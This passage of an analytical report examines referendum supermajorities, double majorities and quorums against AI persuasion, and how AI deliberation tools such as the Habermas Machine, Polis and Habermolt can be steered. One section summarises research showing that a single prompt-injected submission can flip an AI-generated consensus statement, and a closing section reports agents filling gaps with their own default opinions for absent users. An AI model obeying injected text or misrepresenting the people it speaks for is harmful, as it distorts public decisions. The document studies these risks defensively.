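This pattern holds whenever voters agree on how to rank the possible situations from most to least favorable to the proposal, and a majority would reject it without new evidence. Most voters then do at least as well under any supermajority as under simple majority. If all voters would also agree on whether to approve the proposal once they knew the facts, every voter does best under unanimity. Otherwise, each voter has a preferred threshold, and a stricter one blocks too many proposals that the voter would want.

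Alonso and Câmara point out that voters could do even better by promising to reject any proposal that came without full evidence, and otherwise deciding by simple majority. But the majority would want to break that promise once partial evidence favoured the proposal, so a voting rule is easier to enforce.

The results depend on some demanding assumptions:

- The politician controls all the new evidence, and voters have none of their own.
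- The politician can't hide or falsify the result, and everyone knows how the test works.
- Voters start with the same beliefs, update them by Bayes' theorem, and all vote.
- The politician knows what each voter stands to gain or lose.

A government that commissions the only official study of its own amendment fits this model fairly closely. A 60% rule would give the government a reason to order a more searching study. A campaign that uses deepfakes or private chatbots is very different from the model, so the prospect of better evidence is a poor reason to rely on a higher threshold against AI.

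### When the messages are private

Private messages can get a proposal approved when no public announcement could. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (Castiglioni and Gatti, 2020) gives an example with seven voters, six of whom form three pairs. The proposal gives ½ to each member of one pair and takes 1 from each member of the other two pairs, while the seventh voter always gains. A pair will vote Yes only if it is at least two-thirds sure of being the winning pair. Two pairs can't both be that sure after the same announcement, so no public announcement can get the proposal a four-vote majority.

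The sender privately advises the winning pair, the seventh voter and one randomly chosen loser to vote Yes. Any member of a pair who receives this advice has a two-thirds chance of being a winner, which is just enough to persuade them to follow it. All four vote Yes, so the proposal passes every time.

A higher threshold helps in this example. The sender can mislead only one loser per ballot on average before the advice stops being believable. If the proposal needs five votes, the sender has to mislead two losers, so it can pass at most half the time. With six votes the maximum falls to a third, and with seven to a quarter.

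*Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, voters have some information of their own, and without outside influence a large electorate would choose as if it knew all the facts. But a persuader who sends voters additional private messages can bring about any outcome, including the opposite of what they would choose if fully informed.

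The method relies on how voters interpret a close result. The persuader nearly always sends everyone an accurate message about which option is better, but on rare occasions sends almost everyone an empty message and a few people a false one. Voters know this. They also reason that their own vote matters only if everyone else is tied, which is far more likely when most people have received an empty message. A voter who hears that No is better therefore concludes that, if her vote matters, the message is probably false, so she votes Yes. Most other people who got the same accurate message also vote Yes, and the worse option wins.

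Supermajorities don't stop a manipulated approval. Heese and Lauermann show that unless committed voters settle the result by themselves, the same messages work under any threshold, and the persuader doesn't need to know the threshold. That exception could matter in practice. If 42% of voters would oppose longer emergency powers whatever they heard, no persuader could get the proposal past a 60% threshold, though one might still get it past 50%.

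The result shouldn't be treated as a forecast, because Heese and Lauermann also prove that voters who receive the same messages could behave differently and reach the right outcome. Few people in an electorate of ten million decide how to vote by imagining a tie, either. In one of their numerical examples, the persuader still almost always wins when 40% of the 199 voters take messages at face value, but the other 60% still reason about ties. The paper does show that a high threshold can't guarantee an honest result when a persuader can speak to voters privately. In the same model, public messages can't manipulate a large electorate in this way, which supports making campaigns' claims public.

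### Majorities of voters and regions

A double majority adds a geographical condition. In Switzerland, a constitutional amendment needs more than half of the votes nationwide and must also win in a majority of cantons (the country's member states). Twenty cantons count as one vote each and six half-cantons as half a vote each, so an amendment needs at least 12 of the 23 cantonal votes. Switzerland adopted its double majority in 1848, after a civil war in which Protestant-led Radical cantons had defeated Catholic conservative ones. Swissinfo's *Switzerland is not unique in its double majority system* explains that the rule reassured the losers that bigger cantons couldn't dictate to them.

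By the end of 2020, the Swiss cantons had blocked only two citizens' initiatives that most voters supported. The first was in 1955 and the second in November 2020, when 50.7% of voters backed making companies liable for human rights and environmental abuses abroad. Swissinfo reports that an amendment on family policy proposed by parliament failed the same way.

Australia requires a national majority and a majority in at least four of its six states to amend its constitution. Voters have approved only eight of 45 proposed amendments. Of the 37 that failed, 32 did not win a national majority, so they would have failed even without the state requirement. The other five won nationally but failed in the states, which fits Swissinfo's figure of about one in ten proposals. One of those five, in 1977, had 62% support.

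A double majority mainly changes where an attacker who wants approval needs to win votes. Suppose the electorate of ten million lives in five regions, and the emergency-powers proposal must win in three of them as well as nationally.

| Region | Voters | Honest support | Extra votes needed to win the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 million | 52% | None |
| B | 3 million | 46% | 120,000 |
| C | 1 million | 43% | 70,000 |
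| D | 1 million | 41% | 90,000 |
| E | 1 million | 40% | 100,000 |

Region A already supports the proposal, so the attacker can meet the regional majority requirement with the fewest extra votes by winning C and D, which takes 160,000. The attacker needs 300,000 extra votes nationally in any case and can collect the other 140,000 anywhere. The regional requirement doesn't raise the total, but the attacker has to reach 47% of voters in C and 60% in D instead of choosing the voters who are easiest to persuade across the country.

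An attacker who wants to block a proposal gains far more from the regional rule. Suppose another amendment has 60% support in A, 58% in B, 53% in C, 47% in D and 46% in E, and 56% nationally. To defeat it under a simple majority, the attacker must take away 600,000 votes. Under the regional rule, taking away 30,000 votes in C is enough. At 15 votes per hundred conversations, the attacker needs to reach 200,000 people instead of four million.

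Small regions in Switzerland are equally attractive to someone trying to block an amendment. Swissinfo estimates that 9% of the country's voters could in theory stop one if they formed a bare majority in each of the smallest cantons. But those cantons don't always resist change. In June 2026 a proposal to cap Switzerland's population failed nationally, but IamExpat's *SVP’s “No 10 million Switzerland!” initiative fails in referendum vote* reports that 65.9% supported it in Appenzell Innerrhoden, one of the smallest cantons.

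A country that requires a double majority also has to be more careful about targeted advertising. Letting campaigns target adverts by region helps small groups afford them, but it helps a campaign against approval concentrate on a small region whose vote could block it. That campaign's national opponents may never see those adverts. A public archive should therefore show how much each campaign spends in each region, and make a sudden burst of spending in a small region easy to spot.

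### Quorums and boycotts

A proposal can win a supermajority even when few people vote. In April 2025 the Marshall Islands approved six constitutional amendments, each with the necessary two-thirds of the vote, but Egger and Magni-Berton put turnout at around 10% of registered voters. At that turnout, about 7% of registered voters can pass an amendment, which is a small group for an attacker to mobilise.

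A turnout quorum is meant to prevent this by making the vote valid only if enough people take part, but it also gives opponents a reason to stay at home. Suppose 60% of the electorate would normally vote, and 60% of those voters support a proposal. Supporters make up 36% of the electorate and opponents 24%. If the quorum is 50% and opponents making up slightly more than 10% of the electorate stay at home, the vote is invalid, even though about 72% of the votes cast are Yes.

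In June 2025, Italy held five referendums on changing employment and citizenship laws. Senior politicians in the governing coalition urged people to abstain instead of voting No, and turnout was about 30%, well below the required majority of the electorate. Egger and Magni-Berton report that eight of nine Italian referendums met the quorum between 1974 and 1995, but only four of 34 have done so since.

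A boycott suits an AI persuader because people only have to not vote. In the petition experiments, AI could get people to act, but someone who wants a vote to fail on turnout already has the help of everyone who wasn't going to vote anyway. Boycotts also weaken the secret ballot. If all the opponents stay away, anyone seen at a polling station looks like a supporter, and neighbours or employers can pressure them.

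An approval quorum instead requires the Yes votes to reach a certain share of all registered voters. Opponents then gain nothing from a boycott, because staying at home does no more to defeat the quorum than voting No. But if the quorum is set too high, a proposal that most voters support can fail without an attacker having to persuade anyone. In Lithuania's 2024 referendum on dual citizenship, 74.5% voted Yes, but the amendment failed because they made up only 43.4% of registered voters and the constitution required more than half.

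When citizens in Slovenia challenge an ordinary law, opponents must win the vote, and their No votes must equal at least 20% of the electorate. In November 2025 opponents of an assisted-dying law met both conditions, with 53.4% of the vote on a turnout of 40.9%, or just under 22% of the electorate. Neither side can gain from a boycott under this rule. But it lets a law stand when few people vote, which is a weak basis for saying that the people have consented to a constitution. For ratification, a moderate approval quorum, perhaps a third of registered voters, looks safer than either a turnout quorum or Lithuania's rule.

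### Are unequal votes justified?

Under a 60% threshold, 40 No votes offset 60 Yes votes, so each No counts one and a half times as much as a Yes. Under a two-thirds rule, it counts twice as much. The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects in *Counting the Many* (2014) that supermajority rules treat citizens' judgments unequally and favour existing law. She prefers procedures that slow majorities down without letting a minority overrule them, such as repeated votes.

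Anthony McGann argues in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* (2004) that supermajority rules protect only those minorities who like the existing law. A minority that suffers under the law needs allies to change it, and a higher threshold means it needs more of them. Under majority rule, losers also have a better chance of joining a new majority later.

Requiring a majority of regions as well as of voters also makes votes unequal. Swissinfo calculates that one vote in Appenzell Inner Rhodes counts as much as 35 to 44 votes in Zurich. Reformers have suggested ignoring the cantonal result when more than 55% of voters say Yes, or giving larger cantons more votes, but most cantons would have to approve the change, and many would lose influence.

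Defenders reply that a lasting transfer of power isn't like an ordinary law, which the next majority can repeal. Swiss law makes roughly this distinction. ch.ch's *Popular majority and majority of the cantons*, an official guide, says that a popular majority is enough for ordinary laws. The constitutional text in International IDEA's *Requirements for a referendum to pass* requires majorities of both voters and cantons for constitutional amendments, for joining supranational communities, and for emergency laws that have no basis in the constitution and last more than a year. Such emergency laws are very close to the running example.

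This is a good argument for making such powers hard to grant, but not for making them equally hard to take back. As with second votes, the stricter rule can apply only to adding powers, while a simple majority can remove them. Otherwise, if manipulation raised support for the emergency-powers proposal to 61% and its effect then faded, the 53% opposed to the proposal couldn't repeal it.

The threshold must also be adopted legitimately. Florida's voters adopted their 60% rule in 2006 with just under 58% of the vote, less than the rule itself requires. A government could also lower a threshold by simple majority shortly before a vote it expected to win narrowly. Any change to the threshold should meet the existing threshold and apply only to later proposals.

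### When the manipulator wants nothing to change

Suppose an amendment would limit how AI companies use citizens' data, and 65% of voters support it before any manipulation. A company that runs a popular assistant would have to cut support by 15 points to defeat it under a simple majority rule, but only by five under a 60% rule. It could cut five points by reaching a third of voters and turning a net 15 of every hundred of them against the amendment. With a double majority, it could concentrate on one small region, and with a turnout quorum, it could advise people that voting wasn't worth their time.

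Alonso and Câmara's argument about evidence also reverses when the persuader wants a No. Under a stricter approval rule, the persuader has to convince fewer voters and can reveal less. Under unanimity, one doubtful voter is enough to block approval.

Alonso and Câmara suggest setting different thresholds for different recurring subjects when the persuader's leaning is clear in advance. A 60% rule for expanding government power makes sense because governments usually want more of it, but a 60% rule for regulating companies would help the companies, which usually resist regulation and have the means to manipulate the vote. An amendment that gives the government new powers over AI companies both expands government power and regulates companies, so no threshold protects it from both sides.

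Expiry dates are another way to deal with a government that already has the powers it wants. If emergency powers end after five years unless 60% of voters renew them, the government needs a supermajority to keep them.

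## How do AI deliberation tools arrive at a consensus, and who can steer them?

Thresholds, waiting periods and expiry dates apply to a text that somebody has already written, but AI systems can now help a group write that text. In AI-mediated deliberation, an AI system summarises people's views, drafts common statements or moderates their discussion. Unlike the automated moderator in Fishkin's online polls, some of these tools draft the statement that the group then endorses. Whoever controls such a tool before a referendum could influence both the wording of the proposal and the official account of what the public wants.

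### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-tested tool of this kind and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how a group of about five people uses it:

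1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model turns these opinions into 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce a shortlist.
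5. The members rank the shortlist themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's statement.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement. The system uses the critiques to produce revised versions, which the members also rank.
7. The members choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

All this takes about 15 minutes per question. The members never talk to one another.

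The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares the candidates in pairs. Suppose five people discussing emergency powers must rank three candidates: (A) extend the powers to sixty days, (B) allow a second thirty days if parliament agrees, and (C) keep the present thirty days. Two members rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. B, the compromise, beats both A and C by three to two, so it wins even though only one member ranked it first.

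If the second model makes one mistake and predicts that the last member prefers A to B, A beats both other statements by three to two. The members still vote on the shortlist, but it may not include B, the statement the group would have chosen.

The method also prevents similar statements from splitting the vote. Under a simpler rule, an operator could weaken an option by generating several versions of it.

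### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults living in the UK. In one, Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. Each mediator was a randomly chosen group member who received some training and a bonus for each winning statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The contest was fairly easy for the machine because the mediators were amateurs and neither side could revise its statement after critiques. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority view.

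In three other sets of groups, members preferred the statement revised after critiques to the original 64% to 68% of the time. People might simply like a text more after working on it, so a further experiment compared statements from a machine that had received the critiques with statements from one that hadn't. Members still ranked the statements from the machine with the critiques higher.

Opinions on the questions themselves also moved closer together. The majority's lead over the minority within a group grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions didn't converge. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than anything particular to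 AI.

The majority grew more often than the minority, in 29% to 32% of discussions compared with 20% to 26%. The statements still seem to have reflected dissenters' views. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, by a measure that compared the text with members' opinions.

The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that slanted statements had caused these shifts, but their test could easily have missed a small slant. Even a small slant would matter, because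 the emergency-powers proposal needs a shift of only three points to pass, a quarter of the twelve-point shift on asylum.

### Statements that both sides support

Polis is an open-source platform where participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. Its software groups people who vote similarly and moves the statements that every group supports to the top.

Imagine 100 people voting on statements about emergency powers, with 70 in a group that generally trusts the government and 30 in a group that doesn't. One simple way to measure support across groups is to multiply the two groups' shares:

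| Statement | Trusting group (70) | Distrustful group (30) | Overall | Cross-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the powers to sixty days | 90% | 10% | 66% | 0.09 |
| End the powers whenever parliament votes to end them | 60% | 70% | 63% | 0.42 |
| Keep the present law | 10% | 90% | 34% | 0.09 |

An ordinary poll would rank the sixty-day extension first, but the cross-group score favours parliament's right to end the powers, which has majority support in both groups. This doesn't settle how long the powers should last, and a reader who saw only the top statement might not realise how divided people were on the length.

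Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that voting on separate statements also reveals little about people's reasons. But such voting doesn't require a language model to predict anyone's opinion, and an outsider with the votes can recalculate the result.

A group can also publish several statements that represent its different views in proportion. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) asked 100 Americans about abortion policy and aimed for five statements, each representing 20 people. Their procedure scores each possible statement by the lowest rating among the 20 people who like it most. It picks the statement with the highest score, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search with the rest. If any 20 people would all rate some possible statement at least "very well", the procedure guarantees that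 at least one of them gets a statement they rate that highly. The guarantee assumes that the AI predicts ratings and writes statements perfectly, but GPT-4o's predictions were off by almost one point on a seven-point scale. Even so, when Fish and colleagues matched the statements to a new sample of 100 people, 84 said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A 2025 follow-up with the same main title turns the procedure into a working tool called PROSE. A list of five positions can't be put to a Yes or No vote, but it would show the drafters of an amendment which objections they have to answer.

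### The question, the training and the goal

The people who set the question have the first chance to steer the result. If they ask whether emergency powers should last sixty days or ninety, the tool will look for common ground between sixty and ninety, and members who want thirty can say so only in their critiques. Polis participants can submit their own statements, but *Toward building deliberative digital media* notes that many Polis projects use people or AI to moderate those statements. A moderator who rejects a statement as off-topic prevents anyone from voting on it.

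The model that predicts rankings can misjudge some people more often than others, depending on how it was trained. Tessler and colleagues trained the Habermas Machine on the answers of 2,473 people in the UK, and they report in their 2026 paper that people over 65 were underrepresented. They also warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or another language. Each member has an equal vote in the simulated election, but a member whose vote the machine often gets wrong has less influence. The small model trained for this task did better than a much larger general-purpose one, so whoever collects the training data has considerable power over the outcome.

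The standard a tool uses to choose a statement can change which one wins, even if the tool predicts every member's rating correctly. Suppose four members rate statement X at 9 out of 10 and the fifth rates it at 1, while all five rate statement Y at 6. X has the higher average, 7.4 against 6, but Y has the higher minimum. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine could use either standard, or something in between. Neither is neutral, and participants would never see the small edit needed to switch between them. In a large group, a machine that maximises endorsement may write something so bland that nobody objects to it.

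Public bodies often can't check these choices. Weinberg (2026) says in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that these bodies lack technical staff, depend on private suppliers and routinely waive their right to audit the software. Weinberg also says there is no established international standard for such AI tools. A government that hired a supplier to summarise the public's views on its own amendment could set the tool's goal in the contract.

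### What the summary leaves out

A summary of thousands of opinions has to omit most of what people wrote. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whether summaries omit more of minority views. It collected opinions from Americans on tariffs and on how AI is changing their lives, 1,000 on each topic, and asked respondents whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Language models then summarised the opinions, and a scoring model rated how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

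Every model represented self-described minorities less well. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers divided the opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. When they used software to pick out unusual opinions, regardless of how the writers described themselves, the gap averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI.

These gaps are modest but not trivial. The best and worst of the 18 models in the wider comparison differed by less than 0.1. The scores are rough, since the scoring model's ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48. Some people who described themselves as in the minority also wrote vague answers, such as that more data was needed, which are hard to represent well. A proportional summary will also give less space to rare views. The results are good evidence that minority views get less coverage, but they don't show how much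 less would be unfair.

These results do not necessarily conflict with the extra weight that minorities got in the Habermas Machine's revised statements. Its groups had only five members, who could each criticise the draft, while nobody got to correct the summary of 1,000 opinions. The Habermas Machine study also measured where a statement fell between agreement and disagreement, while the summary study measured whether the text covered each person's opinion. A statement about emergency powers could take a middle position on the sixty-day limit and still leave out the only objection that farmers on the flood plain had raised.

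*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds that minority views are also often scarce in the models' training data. An attacker could exploit this without lying, by asking for a summary so short that only the most common views fit.

### Fake participants and hostile text

A fake participant in a group of five has a fifth of the votes. The Habermas Machine counts rankings, so participants gain little by exaggerating how strongly they feel, but the voting rule can't detect rankings from fake participants. A fake dissenter might get more than a fifth of the influence, since revised statements gave minorities extra weight.

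Polis has the same weakness as a double majority, because an attacker can concentrate on the smaller group. In the example above, 21 of the 30 distrustful people support parliament's right to end the powers. If 13 fake participants copy that group's votes on everything else but oppose this statement, its support in the group falls to 21 out of 43, just under half. To bring its overall support below half, 27 fake participants would be needed.

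Participants can also write text meant to influence the model instead of the other members. Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* that one such submission can change which side a consensus statement favours, especially when opinion is evenly divided. They tested small, general-purpose models, not the Habermas Machine itself. Their defence screens the submissions, reduces each one to a position and a list of reasons, and trains the model to follow the balance of opinion. When a group clearly leaned one way, this greatly reduced reversals, and most remaining errors made the statement ambiguous. It worked less well for evenly divided groups, which attackers would probably most want to influence. Gudiño and colleagues also expect more sophisticated attackers to get past such filters.

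### Checking the result

Open code lets outsiders see what a tool is supposed to do. To see what it actually did, they also need logs that include the exact question, the model version, its instructions, every submission without the writer's name, and the candidate statements that lost. The losing statements would show whether a popular compromise ever reached the members.

With these records, independent researchers can run the same submissions through other companies' models. A language model can produce a different statement each time, so they should first rerun the original system many times to see how much its statements normally vary. If the published statement lies well outside that range, someone should investigate. Reruns are much less likely to catch a slant that all the models share, and every model in the minority-opinion test had the same kind of gap.

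People therefore have to check the summaries too. Suppose 200 of 10,000 submissions raise an objection that the summary leaves out. Independent readers of a random sample of 500 can expect to find about ten that raise it, enough to notice a pattern. They should write down the main objections before they read the AI's summary, so that it doesn't influence what they look for. Weinberg would ban any tool from public deliberations if independent tests showed that it protected rare and dissenting views less well than human summarisers do.

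Participants can check how the tool has represented them. Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest showing members the rankings the machine predicted for them, so they can correct mistakes. In the emergency-powers example, the fifth member could then have restored the compromise. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes tracing every clause to the submissions behind it. The system would remove a submission and rewrite the clause to see whether it changed. Each participant could normally challenge three clauses per round, and people would have the final say over the text. Nobody has tested the whole scheme yet, and its tracing is only approximate.

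Small groups make a consensus easier to check. Tessler and colleagues describe 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. Each table first agrees on a statement. The AI then looks for agreement among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. Members can read the statements at every level, and a hostile submission can directly affect only one table.

But layers can also magnify a minority's influence. Suppose 1,000 people are divided into ten clusters of ten tables, with ten people at each table. If each level adopted its majority's view, a position could win with only 216 supporters, provided they were six of the ten people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Organisers should therefore assign people to tables by public lottery and let all 1,000 vote on the final statement.

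Verifying participants is the most direct protection against fake ones. Organisers can invite people by lottery, as they do for a citizens' assembly, and check that each person takes part only once. A separate body should hold the list of names, so that the government can't find out who wrote what. These checks can't stop a real participant from pasting in an opinion that a chatbot wrote. If thousands of people ask the same slanted assistant for help with their submissions, even an accurate tool will report the assistant's slant as common ground.

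## Does a consensus reached through AI mediation belong to the people who endorsed it?

Even if nobody tampers with an AI mediator and most participants endorse its statement, the AI still wrote it. A government could present the statement as the will of the people, while its opponents could say that a few hundred people merely approved a computer's draft. Who is right depends on what makes an agreement belong to the people who endorse it.

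### Endorsing a text that somebody else wrote

The simplest answer is that people own whatever they freely and knowingly endorse. Most people don't write the contracts they sign or the constitutions they ratify. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the drafter is a lawyer, a committee or a language model.

Revel and Pénigaud come close to this position in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025). They argue that there is no single collective will for a tool to discover, because every way of asking people and combining their answers gives a somewhat different picture. In their view, an AI summary becomes legitimate only if people can make sense of it and reclaim it as their own, and even that isn't enough to make it binding.

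People also have to know what they are endorsing. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) includes a sample information sheet that describes the Habermas Machine as a tool for seeking common ground among people who are already informed, not for informing them. If all five members of a group believe a false claim about the last flood, they can freely endorse a statement based on it.

Another advantage of human drafters is that people can ask them what they meant. A language model can produce a plausible reason for any clause, but Revel and Pénigaud point out that nobody can hold the model responsible for the reason it gives. A named person or public body should therefore adopt an AI's draft before anyone votes on it, and be ready to explain and defend every clause. If that happens, machine authorship of the first version seems a weak objection.

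### Must people give one another reasons?

Other theorists care more about how people reached the agreement. Volpe (2025) assesses the Habermas Machine against Habermas's own theory in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*. Volpe accepts that AI can help deliberation, but thinks a consensus generator raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and the tool's implicit rationality. As Zaghouani summarises the argument, optimising for consensus may conflict with "communicative autonomy", which participants lack if they can't contest how a tool represents them.

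Revel and Pénigaud explain that exchange matters to Habermas because people's attitudes change when they have to justify themselves to one another, so "a mere addition of statements is no substitute for deliberation". Members of a Habermas Machine group never have to answer one another. A farmer might object that the army could use emergency powers to flood her fields. If the draft turns this into a phrase about protecting property, no other member has to tell her why the risk is acceptable.

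Members of an assembly that meets face to face may agree just to fit in. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people who never meet may be more candid, and report that their participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They concede that groups that never meet may not develop the trust and empathy that help people carry out an agreement.

Voters in a referendum don't have to justify themselves to anyone, so ratification can be valid without an exchange of reasons. But it is reasonable to require one before telling voters that a group deliberated and agreed, because that claim is meant to carry more weight than a poll. Organisers could meet this requirement by having the group's members discuss the AI's draft together before the final ranking.

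### Who decides what counts as agreement?

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the Habermas Machine's design builds in a narrow idea of democracy, because it overvalues agreement and limits people to writing and rating opinions privately and individually. A language model even generated the questions for the experiments from a few examples, and the designers then removed any questions likely to provoke extreme or offensive answers.

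Zaghouani also describes a broader criticism by Oleart and Palomo Hernández that such tools depoliticise public decisions and bypass the organisations that normally stand between citizens and the state. Farmers who type their opinions separately can't bargain over an amendment or threaten to campaign against it the way a farmers' union can, even if the tool summarises every opinion fairly.

Part of this criticism applies equally to ordinary votes, because somebody chooses a referendum's question and counting rule. But voters can see how their ballots count under one person, one vote, while participants in AI mediation can't easily check how a model turned their paragraph into a predicted ranking. Participants should therefore approve the question, the tool's goal and the voting rule before they start. That approval doesn't help the union, which needs a way to propose its own text.

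Tessler and colleagues describe their AI mediator's output as a proposal that participants can criticise, refine, and finally approve or reject, and say the system isn't meant to produce binding policies on its own. This answers much of the criticism of it if participants really can amend the text or choose another. If they can only accept or reject it, whoever controls the draft still has a great deal of power.

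### When everyone agrees on a vague text

If some members want emergency powers to last thirty days and others want ninety, an AI mediator can win over both groups by writing that the powers should last no longer than necessary.

They may still have agreed on something. According to *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025), the political theorists Niemeyer and Dryzek use the term "meta-consensus" for a shared understanding of a debate, and they separate agreement on which values are legitimate from agreement on which beliefs are credible and agreement on which options are acceptable to consider. The statement about necessity expresses a shared value but doesn't address the options. Tessler and colleagues also count a statement as common ground if it includes both what group members agree on and what they still dispute.

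That kind of agreement is useful for planning the next discussion but risky in a constitution, because a court or the government will later decide what "necessary" means. Organisers can test a vague text by asking its supporters about particular cases, such as whether it would allow a 45-day extension without parliament's consent. If 90% endorse the text but split evenly on that question, they agree on the wording but disagree about what it allows.

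It is unclear how much agreement a mediator has to give up to be specific. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods of turning the same opinions into statements, in each of ten online discussions. Telling a model to be specific raised the concreteness score of its statements from 1.8 to 3.9 out of 5 according to one AI judge, and from 1.4 to 2.9 according to another. But the judges disagreed about whether the specific statements represented participants better than an ordinary AI summary did. One judge rated them better in only 26% of comparisons, and the other in 87%. Organisers would have to ask participants which statement represents them better.

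### Five tests

These disagreements suggest five questions to ask about any AI-mediated consensus:

1. Can participants trace every clause to something they said?
2. Could they refuse the text, and did they know what would happen if they did?
3. Does the text record what people still disagree about?
4. Would a different mediator produce a text with similar effects?
5. Do participants still support it later?

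Tracing clauses exposes content that the AI invented, but a strict version of the test would also reject a good compromise that no participant had thought of. Tessler and colleagues note that common ground often involves a new synthesis. A sensible rule would let the mediator add a new idea if the draft labels it as new and participants vote on it separately.

A ranking can't show whether people would reject a text, because someone who dislikes every candidate still has to put one first. The ballot needs a "none of these" option and should state clearly what happens if it wins. Zaghouani would also let a large enough minority, for example 20% of active participants, force the group to reconsider. An organised group could use this to stall, so it should be able to force reconsideration only once per text.

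Zaghouani wants every draft to record dissent in a line that names the unresolved conflicts of values. A slanted tool could fill that line with a harmless disagreement about wording, so the people who voted against the text should write the line themselves.

Two mediators will rarely produce the same wording, so organisers should compare what their texts would allow in particular cases. A large difference means that the choice of mediator settled something the participants should have decided, though it doesn't prove that either mediator manipulated the outcome.

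Lasting support is the hardest of these to test. Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people would accept an AI-mediated proposal in the long term, and participants in the Dallas deliberative poll drifted much of the way back to their earlier views within ten months. Organisers could ask people again after a month, but support might fall because people had sincerely reconsidered, or hold steady because a campaign to influence them had continued.

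A statement can pass all five tests and still rest on a false belief that participants brought with them.

### One set of opinions, two statements

Suppose 700 people rank the same three texts on emergency powers as the group of five in the Habermas Machine example: sixty days (A), a second thirty days if parliament agrees (B), or the present thirty days (C). Their preferences follow a pattern that Revel and Pénigaud use, with seven voters, to show how reasonable voting rules can disagree:

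| Participants | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | A | B | C |
| 200 | B | C | A |
| 100 | C | B | A |

One mediator picks the text with the most first choices, which is A. Another uses the Borda count, which gives a text two points for every first choice and one for every second choice. B wins under this method with 900 points, against 800 for A and 400 for C.

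If participants endorse any text among their top two, 57% endorse A and everybody endorses B. Each mediator can truthfully report that a majority endorsed its statement. The Habermas Machine's voting rule would choose A, because A beats each of the others by 400 to 300.

Suppose participants proposed A and C, and the AI combined their demands for more time and for parliamentary control into B. Both statements can pass the tracing test if the mediator labels B as new.

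The option to refuse changes the figures. If rejecting B means keeping the present law, the 100 people who like C best have a reason to reject B, and its support falls from 700 to 600, while support for A stays at 400. An honest record of dissent would show that 300 people ranked A last, or that 400 people would have preferred A to B.

Changing the mediator changes the winner, so neither text passes that test. But the same rankings show that most people prefer both A and B to the present law. The group has agreed that the powers should sometimes last longer than thirty days, but not on whether parliament must approve the extra time.

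Support for B would probably last longer. If 50 of A's supporters came to prefer the present law, A would lose its majority, whereas B could lose up to 249 supporters and keep its majority.

In a direct vote between A and B, A would win by 400 to 300. Someone could still argue for B because it has much broader acceptance, and the rankings can't settle which standard is right. The group therefore has to choose its rule before anyone sees the opinions. If the government chooses the rule afterwards, it can pick either one and still claim majority support.

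The example also shows why the power to accept or reject a text isn't enough. If everyone voted according to these rankings, either text would pass in a referendum against the present law, A with 57% and B with 86%. Whoever chose the text for the ballot would therefore determine whether parliament had a say.

### When AI deliberates for absent people

The participants above at least read and ranked the texts themselves. On Habermolt, the public platform that Low and colleagues built, AI agents can do this while their users are away. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the answers. At intervals the user sets, it checks the open discussions and joins those it judges its notes sufficient to address. It then writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the candidate statements and sometimes adds one of its own.

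The user can correct any of this later, and a weekly email points out an action that may misrepresent them. But of 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked, so their silence can't count as endorsement.

The agents' opinions also resembled one another. Low and colleagues measured how similar opinions within the same discussion were, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes about the user didn't make opinions more distinctive, and agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the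 size of the difference is uncertain, but the pattern suggests that models filled gaps in their notes with their own usual answers.

This could easily create a false consensus, even if nobody lies or attacks the system. Suppose 1,000 people are evenly divided on an amendment, and the agents for 300 of them have too little information and default to Yes. If half of those 300 people would have said No, measured support will be 65% instead of 50%.

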